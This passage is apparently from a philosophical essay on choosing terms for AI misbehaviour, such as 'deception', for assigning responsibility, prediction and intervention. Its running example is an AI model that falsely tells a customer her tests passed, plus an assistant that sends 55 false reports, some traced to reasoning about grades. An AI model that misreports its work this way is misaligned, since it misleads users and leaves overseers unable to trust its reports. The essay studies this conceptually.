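Assigning responsibility requires a term for the outcome. If a customer released faulty software because an assistant told her the tests had passed, a court can establish that the message misled her without knowing which process produced it. The court may also ask what the company knew or intended, but that is a question about people. The company couldn't settle the matter by citing its own definition of the term. Cappelen imagines an all-knowing god announcing that "torture", as English speakers now use it, doesn't cover waterboarding. He thinks the debate about waterboarding would continue, because people are arguing about what the word should cover.

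To be useful for prediction, a term must be projectible, meaning that what holds for its known cases tends to hold for new ones. Such a term may be broader or narrower than the old one. Splitting a category doesn't always help, as Luikham found with probes for subtypes of deception. A developer should therefore try several ways of grouping past cases and keep the one that best predicts the kind of new cases she cares about.

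A developer who wants to intervene needs terms that group behaviors by cause, in enough detail to separate those that need different remedies. She could treat the habit and the reasoning about grades as one problem if having graders read the log stopped both, but she would need two terms if it stopped only the reasoning. Comparing remedies gives her a reason to choose one level of detail over another, though it doesn't remove Craver's problem about detail.

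One false report can matter for all three purposes, so a company may need several terms. In the example, it could tell the public that its assistant sent 55 false reports, give its engineers the breakdown by cause, and tell both groups how many reports it couldn't trace to a cause.
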